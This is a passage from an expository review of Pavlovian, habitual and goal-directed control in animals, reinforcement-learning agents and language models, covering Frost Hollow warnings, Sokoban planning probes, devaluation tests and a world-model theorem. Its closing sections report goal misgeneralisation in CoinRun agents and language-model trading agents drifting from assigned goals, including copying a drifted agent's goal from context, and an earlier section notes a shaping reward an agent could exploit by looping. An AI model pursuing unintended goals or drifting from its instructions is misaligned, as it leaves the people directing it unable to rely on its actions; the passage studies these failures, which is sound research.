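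A stored policy also does not explain why responding changes immediately after a reward is devalued. A mouse can learn how strongly to lick after a tone without learning that the tone predicts sweet water. If the water became unpleasant, the mouse would need new experience to change its policy. Coddington and colleagues did not test this prediction.

Their results add to the evidence against equating classical conditioning with prediction alone. Wörgötter and Porr describe the procedure as an open loop, but a mouse that starts licking before the water comes can drink it sooner.

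## Artificial agents built with a Pavlovian component

A thirsty mouse licks when it expects water, and pigeons expecting food peck even when pecking makes them lose it. A standard reinforcement learner has no built-in responses like these, so its predictions can't directly trigger a response that conflicts with the best action. The conflict arises only if a designer connects a prediction to a particular response. Some engineers have done this on purpose, because a built-in response needs little trial and error and may keep the agent out of danger while it learns.

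### A prediction with a trigger

The simplest design combines a learned prediction of an event with a fixed rule for responding. Learning changes the timing of the response but not the response itself. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, call this design Pavlovian control, citing a 2014 paper by Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton. The agent makes the built-in response whenever the event is present or the prediction exceeds a threshold, τ (tau), and otherwise does something else.

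The prediction is a state value with another signal in place of reward. Let C be 1 while the event is happening and 0 otherwise. The agent then learns from the usual error:

δ = C + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose a cold wind blows for 2 steps in every 10, γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1 and all predictions start at 0. The first windy step produces an error of 1, which raises the prediction for the step just before it to 0.1. An eligibility trace passes part of the error to earlier steps. If the trace is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, the prediction two steps before the wind rises to 0.081, and the one three steps before to 0.066. After many gusts, the predictions approach the values in the table. The threshold of 2.05 is the one Pilarski and colleagues used.

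| Steps until the wind starts | Prediction | Above the threshold of 2.05? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.55 | No |
| 5 | 1.91 | No |
| 4 | 2.13 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.36 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.63 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.92 | Yes |

An agent that needs three steps to reach shelter would arrive with one step to spare. With a threshold of 2.5, it would set off two steps before the wind and be caught in it. With a threshold of 1.5, it would set off seven steps before the wind and spend most of the calm period in shelter. The designer has to know how long the response takes, because the agent does not learn this from its results.

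The rule also works best when the response doesn't affect the predicted event. The wind blows whether or not the agent shelters, so the prediction stays accurate. If the response prevented the event, each success would lower the prediction until the response stopped. The 1981 learning rule would have caused this problem in the box-avoiding robot.

### Warnings in the Frost Hollow

Pilarski and colleagues tested such predictions in the Frost Hollow, a simulated forest clearing. An agent moves along a row of seven positions. It gains 0.5 units of heat per step in the sun at the centre and can shelter at either end. A gust removes all the heat from an unsheltered agent but does no other harm. In the main version, 6 units of heat earn one point of reward. Collecting them takes 12 steps in the sun, but there are only 8 calm steps between gusts, so the agent has to shelter at least once for every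 point.

A separate learner predicted the wind using only whether it was blowing and some internal measure of time. When its prediction crossed a threshold, the learner sent the agent a one-bit signal. Pilarski and colleagues call this Pavlovian signalling because the step from prediction to signal is fixed. The agent had no built-in reaction to the signal and learned what to do using a variant of SARSA.

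The pairs trained for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with 30 runs in each condition. The wind came at fixed, random or slowly drifting intervals. Agents earned no points without a predictor, but with most of the learned predictors they earned points on all three schedules. Agents that received a perfect forecast usually did best. On the fixed schedule, the learned signal became consistent after only about 200 steps.

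Another version of the predictor estimated the number of steps left before the wind and signalled danger when the estimate was three or fewer. Its estimates started at 0, so it signalled danger constantly for about the first 100 steps of learning. A designer can therefore choose whether an untrained predictor gives false alarms or misses real dangers.

One predictor had no clock, and its prediction rose during a gust and fell afterwards, the reverse of a useful warning. With a learning rate of 0.1, agents that used it still did about as well as those with the other learned predictors. A learner can work out what a backwards signal means, but an agent with a fixed reflex to shelter at this signal would probably have hidden after each gust and come out before the next.

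Even an accurate warning can reduce reward. In an easier version, an agent needed only 4 units of heat to earn a point, and it could collect them in the 8 calm steps without ever leaving the sun. On the fixed schedule, agents without a predictor learned to stay in the sun and earned more than agents with a perfect forecast. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore information is harder than learning without it. The agents with a forecast could eventually have learned to ignore it, whereas an agent with a fixed retreat would have kept losing time in the sun.

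*Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) reports a pilot version with one person, who felt the warning as a vibration in a hand-held controller. He completed 90 five-minute trials, some without a predictor. His scores with and without the warnings did not differ significantly, although on the fixed schedule the wind hit him less when he had them.

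The pilot also compared predictors that divided time coarsely or finely. On the fixed schedule, the coarse predictor gave useful warnings after about two gusts, while the fine one needed six or seven. On the random schedule, the coarse predictor led to fewer hits but also less time in the sun. The only participant was a member of the research team, so the evidence for this trade-off is only suggestive.

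### Four agents and a radio beacon

In the Frost Hollow, the signal never directly competes with the agent's choice of action. Two proposals from 2026 add that competition. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) simulates four agents that search for a radio beacon on a grid of 24 by 36 one-metre cells. The mission ends when their combined measurements can locate the beacon to within half a metre. Doorways may lead to a clear line of sight to the beacon. In some areas, the agents lose GPS and their position estimates become uncertain.

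Each agent combines habitual, planning and Pavlovian components. The habitual component is an ordinary Q-learner. The planning component stores where each move led and what reward followed. After every real step, it replays two stored moves to update its own Q-values. The Pavlovian component learns a state value, V, for each position.

This planner is less flexible than the one in the devaluation examples. It uses a model to update its values but still stores them, along with past rewards. If the beacon became worthless, the old values would remain until new experience and replay changed them.

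The agent mixes the Q-values from the habitual and planning components according to how reliable each component has been. If n of a component's last N prediction errors were close to zero, its reliability score is n(N + 1)/(N − n). For example, if 80 of the planning component's last 100 errors were close to zero and 50 of the habitual component's were, their scores are 404 and 101, and the planning component's weight is 404/(404 + 101), or 0.8.

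However, the planner's errors in the agent's next position are measured as a fraction of the longest possible distance on the grid, while the habitual component's errors are measured in units of reward, with completing the mission worth 100. Both components use the same cut-off for "close to zero", so the planner's weight depends partly on the choice of units.

Pavlovian value enters when the agent chooses a move:

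Score of a move = mixed Q-value + βg

Here β sets the strength of the Pavlovian influence and is 1 in the simulations. If V is the value of the current position, the term g is |V| for a move into a doorway from a place with no line of sight, −|V| for a move into an area without GPS, and 0 for any other move. Unlike a plain state value, g differs between moves, so it can change which move the agent chooses.

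Suppose entering a doorway has a Q-value of 2 and the only alternative has a Q-value of 3. Under a common choice rule, the agent enters the doorway 27% of the time. If V is 4, the doorway's score rises to 6 and the agent enters 95% of the time.

If V is −4, the agent still enters the doorway 95% of the time, because the formula ignores the sign of V. The engineers therefore decide that the agent should approach doorways, and learning determines only how strongly it does so. In the pigeon model, the push to peck weakens when the light loses value. Shan and colleagues also assume the agents have already learned which features of the building predict good or bad results, so the simulation leaves out much of the conditioning that inspired it.

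### What the simulations found

Shan and colleagues compared the full design with versions that lacked the planner, the Pavlovian push or both. They trained the agents for 1,200 episodes and averaged the learning curves over 40 runs. The full design was the first to achieve consistently short missions, after about 200 episodes. The plain Q-learner took longer to reach a competent policy. In one example run without the planner, agents with the Pavlovian push wandered at first but completed the mission in 31 steps by the end of training.

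Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) had found the same pattern in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, over 60 runs with slightly different settings. Both papers plot the comparisons as curves and do not tabulate the gains.

Late in training, agents with the Pavlovian push also gave the planner less weight than agents without it. Shan and colleagues propose that the push made the habitual component more reliable by keeping agents out of areas where rewards were hard to predict.

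The evidence that the push makes agents safer is more limited. In one example, agents with a planner but no push passed along the edge of an area without GPS, while those with the push turned away well before it. Shan and colleagues do not report how often each design caused collisions or how many steps it spent without GPS. They ran all their tests in simulation and leave tests on physical robots for future work.

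The design also includes a rough counterpart of hunger. As the battery runs down and the mission goes on, the penalty for each step grows, and the agent chooses its highest-scoring move more consistently. This sped up learning in all versions. But the stored values depend only on position, so a low battery can't immediately make one place more attractive than another. Rats short of salt, by comparison, approached a signal for salt at once.

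### The price of fear

A Pavlovian bias can also make an agent explore more cautiously. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues apply their uncertainty-based weight to Pavlovian fear. Shan and colleagues describe this fear as biasing the actions of a standard reinforcement learner. A related method, MaxPain, keeps separate Q-values for reward and punishment, which makes exploration more conservative.

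Invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a detour earns 6 units of reward and a shortcut earns 10, but the shortcut has a 10% chance of causing a harm that subtracts 20. The shortcut is worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 on average, so a reward maximiser takes it. If fear lowers the shortcut's score by 3, the agent takes the detour. Over 100 trips, it gives up an average of 200 units and avoids about ten harms. That is 20 units per harm avoided, on top of the 20 already counted for each harm, so the fear is worthwhile only if each harm is really worse than 40.

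Fear is more useful if the shortcut is more dangerous than it looks. If the chance of harm is 40%, the shortcut is worth only 2 units. An agent without fear might need 20 trips to learn this and would be harmed about eight times. A fearful agent would avoid all of that harm and earn 80 units more over the same trips.

Because a designer doesn't know in advance which case applies, it seems sensible to make fear strong when the agent is uncertain and let it fade as the agent learns. But an agent that always takes the detour learns nothing new about the shortcut, so its uncertainty may never fall. The agent needs to try the shortcut occasionally or learn about the danger in some other way.

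The simplest alternative is a larger penalty for harm. If the designer raises it from 20 to 50, an ordinary learner will come to prefer the detour even when the chance of harm is 10%. However, the learner has to experience harm before the penalty can affect its choices. The best argument for built-in fear is that it can influence the agent's choices before the agent has learned the value of each action.

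That advantage requires the agent to bring a prediction of danger from elsewhere, such as one based on a warning sign it has met before. Shan and colleagues' agents can do this only in part. They treat every area without GPS as something to avoid, but because they learn V separately for each position, they can't use experience in one such area to judge how strongly to avoid the next.

### Rewarding the route instead

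Another alternative is reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for progress to guide the learner. Shan and colleagues already use a simple form of it. Their agents gain 8 units for entering a doorway from a place with no line of sight and lose 8 for entering an area without GPS. The agents without a Pavlovian push apparently receive the same rewards, so the comparison suggests that the push adds something to this simple shaping.

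Simple shaping can go wrong, though. As written, the rule rewards the agent each time it enters the doorway, so an agent could step in and out indefinitely. With the discount factor of 0.98, receiving 8 units every second step is worth 8/(1 − 0.98²), or about 202, before other rewards and costs, while completing the mission is worth only 100. The simulated agents completed their missions, so they evidently didn't get stuck this way, but the reward rule alone doesn't prevent it.

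Potential-based shaping removes the problem. The designer gives each position a number Φ (phi) that represents how promising it is, and adds this bonus to the reward for each move:

Bonus = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

If Φ is 8 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere, entering gives a bonus of 0.98 × 8 = 7.84. Leaving on the next step gives −8, which discounts to −7.84, so the two bonuses cancel. If Φ is 0 at the end of the mission, the discounted bonuses over the whole mission add up to a constant that depends on the starting position, so they don't change which route is best.

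A designer can produce a similar early preference by giving moves towards doorways higher initial Q-values. If a doorway turns out to be useless, experience will lower those values. Experience doesn't correct the Pavlovian push in this way, because neither β nor the direction of the push changes with learning.

Guidi and colleagues describe related work that uses potential-based shaping once an agent has met a cue of proven value, but they do not compare shaping with the Pavlovian push in their experiment. A fair comparison would give shaped agents and agents with the push the same information about doorways, then move the beacon so that the doorways led away from it. The shaped agents should eventually learn to ignore the doorways, while agents with the push might keep entering them.

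## Habit-like and goal-directed control in trained networks

Shan and colleagues built their agents from separate habitual, planning and Pavlovian components, so an engineer can check which component favoured a move. Many modern agents are instead a single neural network, often trained with a model-free algorithm. If model-free learning produces habits, as the usual theory holds, agents trained this way should all behave habitually.

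"Model-free" can describe either how an agent learned or how it now chooses, so an agent trained by a model-free algorithm doesn't necessarily choose in a model-free way. The training algorithm changes the agent after a reward, while the agent's own computation turns what it observes into an action. In a Q-learner that keeps its values in a table, that computation is a simple lookup, so we can infer nearly everything about how the agent chooses from the algorithm. A neural network may pass an observation through many layers several times before it produces an action. Training strengthens whatever computation in those layers leads to reward, and this might include looking ahead.

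*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theory of when model-free training leads an agent to think. It extends the usual description of a task with "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state instead of the world. A thought earns no reward by itself, so training should favour it only if it improves what the agent does next. In the theory, a network that already contains several sub-policies can use thinking to select between them. Reward alone may therefore not be enough to produce thinking, and in the paper's example the network is first trained on several tasks.

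### A plan inside a box-pushing network

The most direct evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks to play it with a model-free algorithm. The networks had no built-in model of the game, yet they played well and did better when given extra computing time. This looks like planning, though a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

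Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this kind. They trained it on 250 million moves in levels of 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets. The network has three layers and runs its computation three times before every move. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

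Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. To look for these representations, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from weighted sums of the 32 numbers. A probe with only 160 weights can hardly solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's memory.

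The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples a route grew forward from a box or backward from a target, and in others the network dropped a short route that wouldn't work and formed a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves more and more closely.

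A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the plan changed the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory along the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test changes to the agent's own path and 200 to test changes to the path of a box, with random patterns of similar size as a comparison.

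| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the comparison for boxes in the first layer is weak, but the effect in the last layer is hard to dismiss. Early in training, the network also began to benefit from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans fairly well.

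This is good evidence that the network forms a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it judges plans by their consequences is weaker, because it rests largely on individual examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The interventions changed the network's route but not its goal. Training always rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets, and we don't know whether it could pursue any other goal. A network might therefore be able to change how it reaches its goal but be completely unable to change the goal itself. In an outcome devaluation test, such a network would appear habitual even though it plans every move.

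### What a capable policy gives away

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment. This holds whatever algorithm trained the agent, so the result is more general than an example of one network that plans.

The environment is assumed to have a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. At least two actions are available, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another never changes. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward, and its policy chooses each action based on that goal and the history so far.

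The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal joins several of these in sequence, and a goal can also include alternatives, such as fixing a machine or alerting an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ (delta, here unrelated to the prediction error) limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that this limit holds for every goal up to depth n, though the proof needs only a small set of them.

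Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who knows the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, the limit works out as follows.

| Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
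| 500 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but its policy still contains a fairly accurate model because its goals are so long. Rare events are an exception because an error of 0.03 hardly matters for a probability of 0.7 but makes an estimate of 0.01 useless.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two bets. Suppose a lever works with probability 0.7 and the agent has to pull it ten times. The agent can bet that the lever will work at most r times or that it will work more than r times, and it achieves its goal if its bet comes true. When r is 6, the lever works more than six times with probability 65%, so an optimal agent bets on that. When r is 7, the lever works at most seven times with probability 62%, so the agent switches to that bet.

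Richens and colleagues show that an observer can detect this switch from the agent's actions. A switch at 7 means the lever works with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, a switch at 70 narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. An observer who repeats this for every state and action recovers the whole model. A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late, so the error also depends on δ.

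The method fails for an agent that only ever has to reach its goal with its next action. Suppose one lever brings food with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. The first lever is the better choice, but it would also be better if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, so we can't infer from the agent's choice how often either lever works. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such immediate goals puts no useful limit on any of the probabilities. An agent with only these goals can rely on stored preferences without performing any worse.

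The theorem also doesn't cover agents with one fixed goal, such as the Sokoban network, or environments that the agent can only partly observe. Its conclusion may still hold for unreliable agents. In randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues tested failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover an accurate model on average from agents that did well on most long goals.

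Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that every capable agent plans. The policy contains the information in a model, but the agent may or may not use that information to plan. A table that listed the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem without computing anything. No real network could store such a table for a rich environment, so I expect a capable one to compute at least some of its choices.

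The theorem shows that an agent competent at many long-term goals must have learned something about where its actions lead, so we can't call it reactive for lacking that knowledge. Reactive and planning agents still differ in how they respond to a new fact. If the lever breaks, a planner can correct one probability in its model and choose differently for every goal that involves the lever. The table would need a new entry for each of those goals.

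### Spoiling the outcome for a machine

Outcome devaluation tests this kind of response, and the new fact is a change in what the outcome is worth. The obvious way to run the test on a trained network, setting the reward to zero, usually doesn't work because the network doesn't receive its reward as an input. The reward went to the training algorithm, so changing it after training has no effect on what the network computes. The network would fail the test whatever it had learned, as a rat would if the experimenter spoiled the food without letting the rat find out.

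The agent therefore has to learn that the outcome has lost its value in a way that doesn't retrain the action itself. A designer can give the network an input for the current goal, let it encounter the outcome alone in a separate phase, or, if it is a language model, tell it in words. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose but have not run an experiment that would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, devalue the outcome for both by either of the last two methods, and test them without feedback.

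In an invented example of such a test, a delivery robot learns that the left door leads to coffee, worth 1, and the right door to tea, worth 0.6. The robot's network receives the current value of each drink as a separate input. An engineer then sets the coffee input to 0 without changing the network's weights, and compares the network with an exact copy whose coffee input is still 1.

| Training | Goes left, coffee at 1 | Goes left, coffee at 0 | Effect of devaluation |
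|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
| Long | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The second robot seems to have formed a habit, but its network may instead be ignoring the input that gives coffee's value. If coffee was worth 1 on every training trial, nothing in training would have linked that input to the robot's behavior. The robot's persistence is weak evidence of a habit unless the engineer varies the drinks' values during training.

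If the value of coffee varies during training, the network could memorise "go left when coffee is worth 1 and right when it is worth 0" without representing what is behind either door. To check for this, the engineer can also swap the drinks between the doors and hold out one combination of coffee value and drink placement for testing.

| Coffee is behind | Worth of coffee | Correct door | Used in training? |
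|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 1 | Left | Yes |
| Left door | 0 | Right | Yes |
| Right door | 1 | Right | Yes |
| Right door | 0 | Left | No |

In training, moving the coffee made the right door correct, and so did spoiling it. In the last row, where both changes occur, a network that adds up their effects will go right and fetch spoiled coffee. A network that combines the coffee's location with its value will go left. A single untrained combination is a harsh test, so a real experiment would use many layouts.

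Even a robot that passes the test may not be planning, because a successor representation can also adapt to a change in rewards, as *Predictive representations* (2024) points out. To rule out a successor representation, the engineer would have to change what lies behind a door and let the robot discover the change without walking there from its starting point.

Schulz and Scheuber's proposal offers a way to find out why a robot fails. The robot may have a poor record of which action leads to which outcome, or a strong link from cue to action may override a good record. If the record is poor, the robot should be insensitive after both brief and long training, and it should do badly when asked where each door leads. If the link is the cause, the robot should become insensitive only after long training and should still know where each door leads. Silencing the link should then make the robot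 sensitive again, much as overtrained rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive. This last check works only if the engineer can find separate habitual and goal-directed parts in the network.

Schulz and Scheuber also describe their own preprint, in which pairs of identical copies of a small language model took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. So the contingency that distinguishes instrumental from classical conditioning can affect a network even when actions and the number of rewards are matched. They have not yet checked whether giving an untrained copy a description of the training would have the same effect.

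### Running past the coin

An agent can also keep doing something useless because it is pursuing a goal that the experimenter hasn't thought of. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end ran past the coin when it was somewhere else and continued to the end of the level.

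During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had always happened together, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent in a new situation still acts capably but appears to pursue the wrong goal. The agents did reach the end competently, but an agent with no goal might do the same if it had learned to run right and jump over obstacles.

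Success rates can be misleading evidence of goal-directed control. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the standard agent went past coins without seeking them out. An agent trained by another method went back for the coin in a level where the standard agent stayed stuck. Going back is better evidence that an agent is seeking the coin than a slightly higher success rate, because it means giving up the usual direction of travel.

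Making the coin worthless wouldn't show whether an agent runs right out of habit or to reach a goal other than the coin. A habitual agent and one that seeks the end of the level would both keep running, because neither is running for the coin. An experimenter who assumed the coin was the goal would call both habitual. Researchers may have made a similar mistake by calling people habitual when they kept working for a snack they still wanted. A better test would change where running right leads.

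| Change to the level | Habit of running right | Seeks the end of the level | Seeks the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the middle | Runs past it | Runs past it | Collects it |
| End of the level on the left, coin on the right | Runs right | Goes left | Goes right |
| Path to the right blocked, with a detour that starts to the left | Runs into the block | Takes the detour | Takes the detour if the coin lies beyond it |

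No single row separates all three, but the middle row combined with either of the others does. The agent also has to be able to go left. If it never needed to go left in training, it may fail for lack of skill, like the chicks that had never walked away from food. An experimenter should first train it to move in both directions for an unrelated purpose.

More varied training can prevent the problem. In the 2021 experiments, agents ignored the coin less often if it had sometimes appeared at random locations during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These results don't show whether the original agent had learned a habit of running right or a goal of reaching the end, since both would have earned less reward under the new training.

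### Language models and withdrawn instructions

A user can devalue an outcome for a language model just by saying it is no longer wanted. Interpreting the model's response is harder, because the model has learned from text that describes how people plan and form habits. Schulz and Scheuber warn that it may reproduce such descriptions without planning or forming habits itself.

The evidence from choice tasks is thin. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, showed signs of planning in a task presented as text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses the two-step task in connection with Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It argues that performing the task requires at least gradual learning from feedback, a way to use the transition probabilities, and a memory that lasts from the first choice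 to the outcome. Centaur's training makes a human-like score hard to interpret, because a model can predict choices that reflect a mixture of planning and stored values without using either itself.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness more broadly. A model that fails at a task may lack the skill or may not apply it, so the paper compares each model's performance with its abilities. For example, if a model's skill at the separate steps implied that it could complete 80% of tasks and it completed 60%, the shortfall would count against its goal-directedness.

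*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could move to a goal square on fully visible grids. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 wide. Probes recovered a rough map from its internal activity, with about 70% of squares correct. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the decoded map. Many of its mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

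The evidence for plans is weaker here than in Sokoban. A decoder predicted the model's next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. But when Arghal and colleagues edited the model's activity, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. So they could decode something like a plan but couldn't show that it controlled the model's moves.

Arghal and colleagues also added a key to some grids that had no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. This resembles the simulated agent that a food signal drew off its path, although this experiment never paired the key with a reward. They suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. When two equally short paths led to the goal, the model took the one with the key 67.3% of the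 time. It reached the goal slightly less often with a key than without one (71.4% against 75.5%).

Testing whether models persist with outdated instructions comes closer to a devaluation test. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks, such as programming and mathematics problems, into conversations in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when it got the final request all at once, but only 18% after the largest number of changes. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%, and all eight models lost between 34 and 45 percentage points.

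Conversation length alone doesn't explain the loss. The average score was 0.778 for a single request, 0.469 for conversations in which the user changed their mind, and 0.734 for conversations with the same number of turns but no changes. Losing track of what the user wanted doesn't fully explain the loss either. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B a correct list of the current requirements alongside the old conversation, its score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below 0.778. These totals don't show which old requirement caused which failure, but the old conversation seems to lower the score even when the model has the right list.

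Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, repeatedly changed the value of one item in a text and asked for the current value. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B gave 333 wrong answers, and 331 of them were earlier values of the same item. The model still had the current value. In conversations where it answered with an old one, a probe of its final layer gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%.

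Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier parts of a text. Many old values can together outweigh the current one even if none does alone. Suppose the current value scores 2 points higher than each old value, and attention is proportional to e raised to the score. With 8 old values, the current one gets e²/(e² + 8), or 48% of the attention, and with 64 it gets 10%.

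Schulz and Scheuber expect this pattern from a strong link and a good record. Silencing part of the link also helped, at least in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Guo and colleagues corrected 38.4% of the errors by removing the attention components that favoured old values, compared with 8.7% by removing components at random. But the model had not learned through reward to give the old answers, and the old values would disappear in a new conversation, whereas an ordinary habit would have to survive in the network's weights.

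Newer models handle simple changes better, but they still make many errors on complicated records. When prompts included 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. After logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, though both got all 40 right when given the final state directly. These logs require a long chain of updates, so a wrong answer may be an error in tracking the updates rather than a return to an old value.

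Agents that act over many steps can also drift from their instructions. *Technical Report* (2025) describes simulations in which language models traded shares under competing goals, such as making profits and reducing emissions. Models that had drifted after a plain switch of goals nearly always described a mixture of the two goals when asked about their goal at the end. That looks more like a changed goal than a habit, although a model's description of its goal may not match what controls its trades.

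*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models in a similar simulation mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not correct course. They may have copied the agent's pattern of trades or adopted the goal behind it. An experimenter could test which happened by changing the market so that the drifted goal called for different trades. A model that had only copied the pattern would still repeat the old ones.
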